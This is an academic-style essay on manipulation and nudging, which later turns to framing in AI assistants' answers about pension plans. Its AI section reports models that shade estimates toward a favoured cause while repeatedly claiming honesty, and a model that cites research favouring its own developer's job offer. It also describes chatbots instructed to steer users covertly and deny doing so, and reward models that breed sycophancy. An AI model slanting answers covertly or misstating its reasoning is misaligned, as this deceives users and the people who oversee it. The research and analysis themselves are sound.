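Dowding and Oprea think some silences are worse than others. To judge how manipulative an unexplained arrangement is, they imagine how its designer would honestly explain it. Carolyn would say that she put the healthy food at eye level because children are more likely to take it there and she wants them to eat well. A supermarket that auctions its shelves would have to say that it shows customers the highest bidder's products first. They then ask how embarrassed the designer would be to give this explanation, and whether the people affected would feel manipulated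 on hearing it. This is a kind of disclosure test, which asks whether an influence would still work, and people would still accept it, if the influencer were open about what she was doing and why.

Dowding and Oprea apply the same criteria to governments and firms. Mark White thinks manipulation by firms is less objectionable, because customers can go elsewhere, firms don't claim to be acting for their customers' good, and everybody expects firms to do it. Dowding and Oprea answer that customers can leave only if they notice the manipulation and can find a competitor that doesn't do the same. They see no reason why it should be worse to steer people for their own good than for the steerer's benefit. Even when customers have learned to be on their guard, the firm is still trying to do the same thing. Klenk makes much the same point about the car salesman.

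Judging a health campaign and a sweet manufacturer's display by the same criteria can lead to different verdicts, because the campaign may do enough good to justify some manipulation while the display does not. Dowding and Oprea also think a nudge is acceptable, other things being equal, if it replaces something more manipulative. They suggest that a government could provide eye-level space for healthy food in supermarkets that now sell that space to manufacturers.

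### Telling people about a default

If defaults worked only in secret, as Bovens's remark about the dark suggests, designers would have to choose between being open and being effective. Researchers have tested many times whether defaults depend on secrecy.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked several hundred alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of The New York Times to fill in a hypothetical advance directive. The form asked about their general goal for end-of-life care and about five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. The researchers randomly gave some people a form with the answers that prolong life already ticked, and others a form with the answers that favour comfort already ticked. They told half the participants about the defaults beforehand and the other half afterwards. Then everyone filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

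Among people who didn't yet know about the defaults, 46.9% of answers on the five treatments favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2% when prolonging life was, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among people who knew in advance, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of just under 10 points. Those who found out afterwards could change their answers on the blank form, but a gap of 11 points remained.

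So the warning may have weakened the default's effect, but it didn't remove it. The evidence is weaker for individual treatments, because only dialysis showed a statistically significant effect in the forewarned group. The default also made no difference to the general goal people chose. More than three quarters chose comfort whichever form they had, presumably because they already knew what they wanted.

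Participants read in the warning that others were getting the opposite default, so they had little reason to take the ticked boxes as advice. Levy's idea that a default works as an implicit recommendation therefore can't easily explain the effect that remained. But the experiment is a poor test of how people react to a manipulator, because the researchers weren't trying to get anyone to choose comfort.

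Hendrik Bruns and four co-authors ran a laboratory experiment in which the default was to give €8 of a €10 fee to climate protection. They told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. None of these messages significantly changed how much people gave.

Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments on defaults with real stakes and found only one in which disclosing the default weakened it, with the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus falling from 62% to 50%. He also describes a study of a hypothetical apartment purchase, in which disclosure reduced the number of people who accepted luxury extras but not the number who accepted environmentally friendly ones. Perhaps people resist a default more when they can see that the seller gains from it, though one hypothetical purchase is weak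 evidence for this.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. On average, people complied slightly more when they knew about the nudge (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations), but this difference may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias brought the estimate to just below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. Open and covert nudges did equally well in the studies that included a group with no nudge. About 88% of the effects concerned defaults, so the results provide little evidence about nudges that use shelf placement or wording.

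Disclosure also doesn't help people who don't take it in. In several of the studies Michaelsen reviews, about half of participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed the preselected option without disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. Another problem is that the designer was usually the researcher, whose approval participants needed to get paid. One message said that participants who went along with the default would "guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Some participants may have complied to be polite.

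Given these experiments, a designer can't simply assume that her default would stop working if she explained it, so she needs another reason to stay silent. The experiments also suggest that many defaults don't depend on being hidden, which matters if manipulation is hidden influence.

Experiments in which a default still influences people after it is announced don't show that the default isn't manipulative. Someone who reads the announcement and leaves the box ticked may agree with the designer, may not care, or may feel the pull of the default and fail to resist it. The experiments mostly record what people chose, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. Klenk describes a marketing expert, Zaire, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not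 to have children. Klenk finds it particularly pernicious that her knowledge doesn't protect her. The philosopher Allen Wood similarly finds it more appalling than reassuring that people can be manipulated without being deceived.

### Four managers with the same shelf

Suppose four managers run identical cafeterias. Each has carrot sticks at eye level and French fries on the bottom shelf, and all sell the same number of carrots.

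The indifferent manager put the carrots at eye level because the tray fits there, and doesn't care what anybody eats. The profit-seeking manager put them there because people buy more of what is at eye level and carrots have the highest margin. The open manager put them there because she wants her customers to eat well, and she explains this on a sign by the shelf. The silent manager has the same aim but doesn't put up a sign.

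On the unavoidability argument, none of the four designers manipulates customers, because each had to put something at eye level. Ivanković and Moles would also treat the four alike if each designer could predict the effects of every other layout, since all four shelves steer customers towards carrots. Accounts that define manipulation by the designer's intention, or locate its wrong there, would distinguish between them.

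| Account | Indifferent | Seeking profit | Seeking health, open | Seeking health, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Perhaps manipulation | Manipulation, if customers couldn't easily notice | Not manipulation of customers who understand the sign | Manipulation, if customers couldn't easily notice |
| Intention to exploit a bias (Hausman and Welch) | No objection | Objectionable | Objectionable, though she misleads nobody | Objectionable |
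| Careless influence (Klenk) | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on why she chose the shelf and sign | Manipulation |
| Suitable reasons and honesty (Dowding and Oprea) | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Mild manipulation |

Surprisingly, given that one of these accounts is about carelessness, only the hidden-influence view might class the indifferent manager as manipulative. She isn't trying to get anyone to eat carrots, so she doesn't meet the first half of Klenk's definition, and Klenk thinks it would be wrong to call unintended influence manipulation. She also isn't exerting situational influence in Dowding and Oprea's sense. The hidden-influence view might still apply because her customers are no more aware of the shelf's effect than other managers' customers are.

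Her customers could still have reason to complain. If she put a dish containing nuts where people would take it without reading the label, she would be negligent in the ordinary sense, whatever her aims. Klenk's account applies once a designer wants a particular result, so it doesn't provide a general standard for what designers ought to find out. If the indifferent manager notices that her takings have gone up and leaves the tray where it is for that reason, she becomes a profit-seeking manager.

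The two newer accounts differ on the open manager. For Dowding and Oprea, her sign is enough as long as it is honest and she thinks health is a good reason to choose carrots. Klenk would want to know how she chose her method, and whether, if she found out that nobody read the sign, she would look for a better way to explain or be content as long as the carrots kept selling. If she would be content, the sign is an honest addition to a method she would have used anyway. The question seems fair, though a customer who walks past a clear sign has much less to complain about than one who had no sign to read.

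Klenk gives the profit-seeking and silent managers the same verdict, but Dowding and Oprea can explain why most people would mind the profit-seeking manager more. The silent manager believes customers have a good reason to eat the carrots, even though she doesn't tell them what it is, while the profit-seeking manager moves the carrots for a reason that gives customers no reason to eat them.

### Too much manipulation, and too much acceptance

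Klenk expects critics to say that his account makes manipulation too common. Sellers seldom care whether they are showing buyers the reasons for or against buying, so much ordinary commerce would be manipulative. Much kindness might be manipulative too, since someone who comforts a friend is often just trying to make her feel better. Klenk accepts much of this but denies that it is a problem, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He thinks it is wrong when the situation calls for persuasion, and that dealing with children calls for more persuasion as they grow up.

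If manipulation is often harmless, as this reply allows, a critic who shows that Carolyn manipulates her pupils has not yet shown that she wrongs them. A defender of the unavoidability argument could admit that deliberate design is manipulative and still deny that it is wrongful. To answer this defender, Klenk needs to say when people are entitled to an influence that shows them their reasons. A patient deciding about surgery surely is, but it is less clear that a customer choosing between carrots and fries is.

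Klenk's test is also hard to apply consistently. He says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine can avoid manipulating readers without caring about them. But most marketers would replace the poster with a catchy tune if the tune sold more, so they seem very similar to the politician with the good arguments. Perhaps Klenk has in mind a marketer who would refuse the tune, but few marketers would, so most who put up the poster would still count as manipulative on his account.

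Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test has a different weakness because it relies on embarrassment and acceptance. Thaler and Sunstein propose that governments adopt only policies they would be able and willing to defend in public. Dowding and Oprea repeat Wilkinson's objection that some governments are comfortable defending extremely manipulative policies. The same objection applies to their own test, because a shameless designer would feel no embarrassment. They could reply that embarrassment measures only the degree of manipulation, and that an unexplained arrangement is manipulative even if its designer is proud of it. But they want to use that degree to judge whether a policy is acceptable.

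People's acceptance is no more reliable, because it depends partly on what they are used to. Most shoppers know that supermarkets put sweets by the till to tempt them, and would probably shrug at a notice saying so. They might object strongly if only one shop did it. Dowding and Oprea expect Americans and Swedes to weigh autonomy and welfare differently, and they would let each public's own weighting count. That respects people's values, but it also lets an industry make a practice look milder just by making it universal. It might be better to ask shoppers whether they would still accept the sweets by the till after a few months of using a shop that kept them elsewhere.

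## Framing in the answers of AI systems

A woman starting a new job asks an AI assistant which of her employer's three pension plans she should choose. Plan A keeps nearly all her money in shares and charges 0.2% a year. Plan B moves it gradually from shares into bonds as she gets older and charges 0.8%. Plan C guarantees her at least what she paid in and charges 1.2%. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The assistant has to compose the whole answer, which involves more decisions than Carolyn faced in arranging her shelves.

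### What an answer about three pension plans has to settle

Any full reply will settle at least these points:

- which plan comes first
- whether Plan B's fee appears as 0.8% a year or as about a fifth of what today's contribution would otherwise be worth in 30 years (both are true)
- whether to recommend a plan, and how firmly
- what to leave out, such as the cost of switching plans later, or the credit card debt she might do better to pay off first
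- whether Plan C sounds safe or expensive

So P1 holds for the assistant at least as firmly as for a cafeteria, because Carolyn can put every dish on the counter, but no one can include every relevant fact about three pension plans in an answer that a new employee will read.

The assistant could decline to answer. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* reports that when researchers gave seven chatbots an investment question, Google's Gemini told people to consult a professional instead of naming an amount. Declining may still be the right thing to do, but if the woman gets a reply like that and does nothing more, she will end up in whichever plan her employer made the default.

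### Slant in summaries, estimates and advice

Summaries are the easiest answers to check for framing, because researchers can compare them with the original. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 AI systems wrote of BBC News articles. They counted a summary as framed if it put an identifiable interpretation on the story, for example by using judgemental words or assigning blame. One human-written summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system's summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal".

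Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed more summaries than the human writers did. But the human writers framed about 53% of political stories and 31% of stories on health and science, so they don't provide an unframed standard. Models with extra training on such summaries framed less, which suggests that developers can change the rate. The systems are now old, and Pastorino and Moosavi relied on three other models for most of the labelling. Two experts checked a sample and found framing in 16% of the summaries those models had labelled unframed.

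A group at the University of California San Diego tested whether summaries keep the sentiment of their source. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 26.5% did not. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), put the figure at about 22% and broke the changes down by type. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Complete reversals from negative to positive occurred in only 1.4% to 2.2% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these summaries therefore distorted their source by making it more neutral, which does little to promote a product.

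A forecast or a piece of advice has no original to compare it with. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, addressed this by asking models the same question many times while varying a detail that should not have mattered. In one test, they asked for the total number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In other runs, a low estimate helped the good cause. The threshold was the median of the model's own answers when there was no bet, so the estimates of a model that ignored the bet would help the good cause about half the time.

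Betley and colleagues define the bias as 2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the share of estimates that help the good cause. A model scores 0 if the bet has no effect on its estimates and 1 if all of them help the good cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 0.8 over nine such questions, so roughly 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16, which corresponds to 58% of its estimates.

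In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to stay below 40 million spots for the good cause to get the money. In the summary of its reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that it is honest. Other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.6, often stated openly in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and a low score may only reflect weaker preferences about the outcome.

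Another of their tests is much closer to the pension question. A user has an interesting job and an offer of a better-paid but duller one, and asks for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which makes the offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and in 15% when the user's current job was at Anthropic. Its descriptions of the paper also favoured accepting the offer more strongly when the offer came from Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, while most of the other models almost never mentioned one.

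The paper exists, and either description of it might be defensible. A user who gets one answer cannot tell that the same question about a different employer would probably have brought up different research. Any answer has to cite some papers and leave out others, but that doesn't explain why the choice of papers should depend on the employer.

### Whether the wording changes what users do

P2 requires more than slanted answers. The answers must also affect what people choose, and here the evidence is uneven.

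The San Diego group asked 70 people whether they would buy various products. Those who read a chatbot's summary of a review said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original. The difference is 32 percentage points, although the university describes it as "32% more likely". The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. Such summaries are rare, so the result doesn't show the effect of an average one.

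*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the experiment most like the pension case. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged less for each purchase and the other charged less at the end. For any given contribution, one provider left the saver better off whatever the market did, although the choice looked like a trade-off. Some participants could consult a chatbot that promoted one of the two providers, chosen at random.

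Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot was instructed to steer people subtly towards a provider and never admit to favouring one. Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better provider. This rose to 87% when the chatbot promoted that provider and fell to 34% when it promoted the worse one. In another version, participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35% still chose the better one, so the warning made practically no difference.

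These figures probably overstate the effect of framing alone, because the chatbot could argue as well as choose what to emphasize. But an honest answer would also have steered people strongly. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally, it identified the better provider 99% of the time. A chatbot that recommended that provider would presumably have changed many participants' choices, and they would have been glad of it.

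Results on political opinions are mixed. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people in Britain either talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to twelve minutes or record their own views without any AI. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, or gave it no position. The conversations moved people towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough even when the model had no assigned position, which supports P2.

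*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that an ordinary informational conversation had no detectable effect, although explicit instructions to argue for one side made a model much more persuasive. The result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The findings may differ because a long spoken conversation about one topic has more effect than a written one, or because GPT-4o has a stronger slant on feminism than on other subjects.

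In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether the effects of a slanted chatbot add up over weeks of ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

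In this experiment the open attempt at persuasion had about ten times the effect of the hidden one, although Bovens thought that nudges work best in the dark. The two differed in more than openness, because a conversation devoted to a policy probably contains far more argument about it than eight weeks of requests for recipes and emails. Some of the open conversation's effect would also have faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the initial effect of such conversations remained a month later. Still, the covert influence in everyday use that many people fear from chatbots had very little effect here.

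In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the impressive results of persuasion studies have no visible counterpart in the real world. This may be right about politics, where people already have opinions and other sources to consult. It is less reassuring about pensions, because the woman with three plans has no settled view, wants help and may act on the answer the same afternoon. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) had some of about 4,000 Americans talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances. The assistant mostly recommended cutting back, and this changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. The conversation did little to improve their understanding of the economics, so they seem to have taken away the advice more than the reasons for it.

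### Random order, both figures and the user's own criteria

The assistant could list the three plans in random order. This wouldn't make the answer longer, and across many users no plan would gain from coming first. But the model shouldn't choose the order itself. Betley and colleagues asked models to score leisure activities and, separately, to pick one of two activities completely at random for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could consult a clock, partly because it often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14.

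So a developer who wants a random order should have ordinary software produce it. Even then, the order probably matters less than the recommendation, which can't sensibly be random. A shuffled list of plans is also harder to use than one sorted from cheapest to most expensive.

Double framing would give Plan B's fee both as a yearly percentage and as a share of the final pot, and would describe Plan C's guarantee along with the growth she would probably give up for it. Experiments with human speakers and written materials suggest that this weakens framing effects. But four facts about each of three plans would then take twenty-four statements instead of twelve, and she may stop reading before she reaches Plan C.

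A longer answer might also be more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and attributed AI's advantage largely to how much information it could supply and how fast. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. If more information makes an answer more persuasive, giving both versions of every figure could reduce the effect of each frame but still make the user more willing to accept whatever the AI recommends.

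Automatic corrections have their own problems. The San Diego group tried 18 ways of reducing distortions in its models' output, and none worked in all cases. One method divided the source into three parts and gave each about a third of the summary. This makes sense for a news interview, but if a product review mentions only in its last line that the headphones caught fire, that line should probably get more than a proportional share of the summary. Another method made the model less likely to use negative words. This may bring an overly negative summary closer to its source, but a company selling headphones could also use it to make summaries of its reviews more favorable.

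Asking the user for her own criteria is the most promising of the three approaches for pensions. The assistant might ask how long she expects to stay, whether she has expensive debts, and how she would react if her savings fell by a third in one year. If she says she would panic and sell, that is a reason to favour Plan B or C over Plan A. A recommendation based on that answer steers her by her circumstances rather than by the order of a list.

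Some indirect evidence supports this approach. MIT Sloan describes research in which models relied on simple rules of thumb. For instance, they told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when those people had savings. The models did better with a detailed, structured prompt, but ordinary users seldom write one, and what they write affects the advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, a representative sample of people wrote their own requests for GPT-5.2, and the model recommended that men and women invest different amounts in shares. Two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what they wrote. If the assistant asked everyone the same questions, some of that gap might disappear.

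The remaining third came from labels giving the person's gender. Collecting more details about a user therefore carries a risk, because the model may respond to details that should not matter. The questions can also steer users. Someone asked first about a crash may think about safety for the rest of the conversation, while someone asked first about retirement dreams may think about growth. Users also want an answer and may not stay for four questions. Most participants in the fund experiment sent the chatbot a single message.

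None of these studies tested whether a balanced answer about pensions steers users less. On the available evidence, the best answer would probably combine the methods sparingly, by asking her two or three questions, giving both versions of the one or two most important figures, and saying which of her replies the recommendation depends on. It would still influence her, but mostly in ways she could check.

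### How an assistant differs from a cafeteria

Carolyn has to use one layout for every child in the queue, but an assistant can word each answer for the person who asked. The woman might read about security if she seems anxious and about growth if she seems ambitious.

It is uncertain how much tailoring and conversation add to persuasion. Argyle (2025) found that messages tailored to the reader, and interactive conversations, persuaded people little better than a single generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by contrast, found that conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model. This second result is evidence about the effect of conversation rather than tailoring.

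A designer could also have a model search for the wording that works best on a particular audience. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) treats a frame as a message that sets what the audience believes before it hears any evidence. The designer looks for the frame that leads to the action she wants. In the paper's demonstration, language models both propose advertising slogans and stand in for the customers. The paper also proves that when the rest of the message is fixed, a small error in predicting people's beliefs can make a large difference to the result. Such errors matter for Ivanković and Moles's defence, which covers only designers who can reliably predict the effects of every option. A cafeteria manager has only a handful of layouts to compare, but the pension question has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, so hardly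 anyone could reliably predict the effects of them all.

Users can also question an assistant, which they cannot do with a shelf. The woman can ask why Plan B came first, or ask for the best case for Plan C. This will probably give her a fairer picture than the first answer did, but she is asking the same system that produced the slant. The chatbot in the fund experiment had instructions to hide its preference, and the models in the giraffe test often asserted their honesty while their estimates moved towards the good cause.

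She could use Betley and colleagues' method and ask again in a new conversation with one detail changed, such as the name of the company that runs Plan B. This would still be a crude test, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The researchers needed many runs to separate a bias from chance, and outsiders can repeat the test more easily than she can.

The third difference is scale. One school may put its desserts in a tempting place while another does not, and a customer who dislikes one financial adviser's habits can find another adviser. When millions of people consult the same model, the way it frames answers pushes them all in the same direction. Greubel and colleagues note that Bank of America's assistant Erica had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025. Erica is an older kind of system that gives predefined responses, so a change to one sentence could reach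 everyone who receives that response. If each user made one decision, a shift of one percentage point would change about half a million decisions.

Using several models may not provide much variety either. All seven chatbots in the University of Georgia article recommended withdrawing 4% of retirement savings a year to every hypothetical person who asked. This rule is conventional and may be sensible, but a human planner would probably have adjusted it for at least one of them.

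### Can an answer be neutral?

A woman choosing among three pension plans doesn't want an assistant to present them neutrally if one is clearly worse for her. People usually ask for neutral answers about politics, where many think an assistant shouldn't take sides.

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives the example of an answer about a proposed regulation, which can emphasise either consumer protection and accountability or compliance costs and lost flexibility. Both versions can be accurate, and a system can favour one just by making certain facts and examples more likely to appear. Even giving both sides equal space requires someone to decide which sides there are and whether they deserve equal space. For example, few people would want an answer about vaccines to give half its space to the claim that they cause autism.

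In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues conclude that complete neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose ways to approximate it, such as declining to answer, presenting several reasonable views, or being open about a slant. This seems right but incomplete, because approximating neutrality requires a definition of it, and people mean at least two things by a neutral answer.

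An answer can sometimes leave opinions where they were, and the informational conversations in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* came close to this. It is a strange goal, though. If someone believes that crime has doubled when it has fallen, an accurate answer ought to change his mind. For the same reason, the shift that Frantzi and colleagues found when GPT-4o was assigned no position doesn't prove by itself that the model treated feminism unfairly. People may have heard facts that they hadn't considered. The researchers think the shift reflects a tendency built into the model, and they may be right, but it is compatible with either explanation.

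The other meaning is an answer that treats the competing views fairly. Users can judge this to some extent. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, but they saw less slant when the researchers had prompted a model to be neutral. So developers can make answers that more people accept as fair, even if no wording satisfies everyone.

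But an answer can seem fair and still push people one way. In Frantzi and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o almost always flattered or accommodated the user. This affected how people experienced the conversation but had no detectable link to how far their opinions moved. User ratings therefore need a check like Betley and colleagues', which involves swapping the party, company or cause in a question and looking for changes in the answer that the swap can't justify. This can reveal uneven treatment even when people don't agree on what a neutral answer would be, though they will still disagree about which differences between two parties are relevant.

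## Who answers for how an AI frames its answers

Suppose the assistant called Plan C "the safe choice", and the woman with the three pension plans later regrets taking it. P3 is a good reply if she complains that the assistant influenced her at all, but not if she complains that it used the word "safe" because that word sells the plan, pleases readers or keeps them talking.

When customers ask Carolyn why the carrots are at eye level, she can explain. It is less obvious whom the woman should ask about the word "safe", because a developer trained the model, a business may have built the assistant on top of it, and perhaps nobody chose the word.

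### Whose intention it might be

Responsibility is easiest to assign when a business orders the slant. If a bank gives a model instructions like those in the fund experiment, to favour one provider and never admit it, the bank is deliberately using the model to steer its customers, much as a supermarket uses shelf placement. The developer is less responsible, provided it took reasonable steps to prevent this.

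The customer can't tell from the answers that the bank slanted them. Camargo says the same slant could come from the training data, later training on people's preferences, hidden instructions, or changes to word probabilities while the model is writing. Suppose a model would recommend Plan B 30% of the time. A bank could raise this to 60% by adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.3) to the model's internal score for Plan B and subtracting 0.56 from the score for any other option. Another bank could use a model that already recommends Plan B 60% of the time and adjust nothing. Camargo proves that for every adjusted model, there is an unadjusted one that would give the same answers equally often, so nobody can tell from the outputs alone who introduced the slant. An auditor would need access to the system itself. The proof shows what is technically possible, but it doesn't show how often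 companies do it.

A model may also slant its answers without being told to, as Claude did in the donation tests by Betley and colleagues. Whether Claude intended this depends on what an intention is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses a definition under which a system has a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is maximising something. By that definition, Claude probably had the goal of helping the good cause. But the paper argues that even after people settle on a working definition of intention, they still have to negotiate what counts as wanting something.

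OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. A model that decided by itself to nudge users into saving more, as Carolyn nudges children towards carrots, would be going beyond its role.

The last possibility is that no person meant to steer the woman towards Plan C. Jongepier and Klenk explain that if manipulators must be able to act intentionally and technology can't, then technology could make a person's manipulation more effective but couldn't manipulate anyone by itself. On that view, nobody manipulated the woman.

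*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one can attribute an intention to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or the system's foreseeable effects. The last basis differs from the others because a foreseeable effect isn't an intention. A teacher who sets a hard exam can foresee that some students will fail without intending it. Treating foreseeable effects as intentions means holding somebody responsible for them whether or not anyone intended them. That may be a sensible rule, but it needs a separate justification.

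Attributing the intention to the model wouldn't relieve the developer of responsibility either, because the developer chose how to train the model, and the model can't compensate the woman or retrain itself.

### How training selects a frame that nobody chose

Developers commonly train assistants on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their picks. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with this model. This process can shape how the assistant describes a guaranteed pension without anyone having to decide how it should.

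Suppose that half of the assistant's draft answers call Plan C safe, that the drafts are otherwise equally good, and that the reward model scores the reassuring ones slightly higher because the raters slightly preferred them. If the developer uses the higher-scoring of two drafts, users get a reassuring answer 75% of the time. With eight drafts, they get one 99.6% of the time, because they get a different answer only if all eight drafts leave out the word "safe". Nearly every user then reads wording that the raters only slightly preferred.

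*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an experiment that used this method with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked for answers that could disempower users, for instance by distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values. The preference model sometimes chose such answers even when alternatives without this risk were available. Users also sometimes rated such conversations favourably, probably because they rate how satisfied they are at the time, not how the advice turns out. The woman would probably have given her answer a good rating on the day.

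Reward models also make mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how superficial features of an answer, such as unnecessary length, correlated with the choices of preference models and of people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so the models favoured features that people slightly disliked. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that reward models can push training towards familiar phrasing and away from quality. A padded answer exploits a flaw in the scoring but may only annoy the user. Flattery is more worrying because it can influence the user as well as raise the score.

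Written principles don't reliably prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had several models judge texts by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear. It then fitted a reward model to each model's judgements, using named qualities to show what was being rewarded. The reward for sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, so the same principles produced different incentives depending on which model did the judging.

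The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that the update made the model excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited this. OpenAI traced the problem partly to changes meant to take better account of user feedback, and it seems unlikely that anyone at the company wanted the model to flatter users.

### When nobody has noticed the frame

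The accounts of manipulation differ on whether a developer has done anything wrong if it trained its assistant on ratings and never looked at how the assistant described pensions.

Hausman and Welch object to one person imposing her will on another. Nobody here was trying to get the woman to choose Plan C, so their objection applies only if the model itself counts as an agent with a will. That is odd, because Dr Reed chose "90% survive" because it worked on people, and the word "safe" won for the same reason. Reed knew this, but the developer used a procedure that favoured wording that worked without anyone learning that it had.

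Ivanković and Moles's defence gives no reason either to excuse the developer or to hold it responsible, because the developer couldn't predict what effect its own wording, or any other, would have.

Klenk's account gives the firmest verdict. The developer wanted users to approve of its answers, and it used a method that would have favoured the word "safe" whether or not the word helped anyone see a reason. This was careless influence, which the developer could have avoided by also scoring answers on whether readers understood the fees afterwards. On Klenk's definition, the developer manipulated the woman into liking the answer. It is less clear that it manipulated her into choosing Plan C, since nobody was aiming to make her choose any particular pension.

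Klenk seems right about the approval. The woman's lost savings are better described as the result of negligence. The developer would probably have noticed the pattern by reading a few hundred of the assistant's answers about pensions, and a developer that offers financial advice to the public ought to read them.

### Influence as a side effect and influence as a means

Every useful answer influences the person who reads it, so a developer can't train a useful assistant to have no influence, but it can try to avoid rewarding the assistant for that influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) expresses this idea mathematically. The paper predates ChatGPT and concerns agents and recommendation systems, but its distinction between having influence and being rewarded for it applies to assistants too.

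"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs and preferences are examples. The paper uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If the arrows lead from an AI system's action to the delicate state, and from there to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to control that state. If the arrows reach the state but don't continue to the reward, the system may still affect the state but gains nothing by doing so.

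Ordinary training looks for the action *a* that maximises the reward *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *Z*(*a*) is the delicate state that the action produces. Farquhar and colleagues propose maximising *U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*)) instead, where *d* is some default action. This formula uses the delicate state that the default would have produced, whatever action the system takes, so changing that state can't raise the reward.

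In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. The modified agent gets its score as if the person were still on the path, so it goes the long way. It takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason, so it responds to the change but won't cause it for its own benefit.

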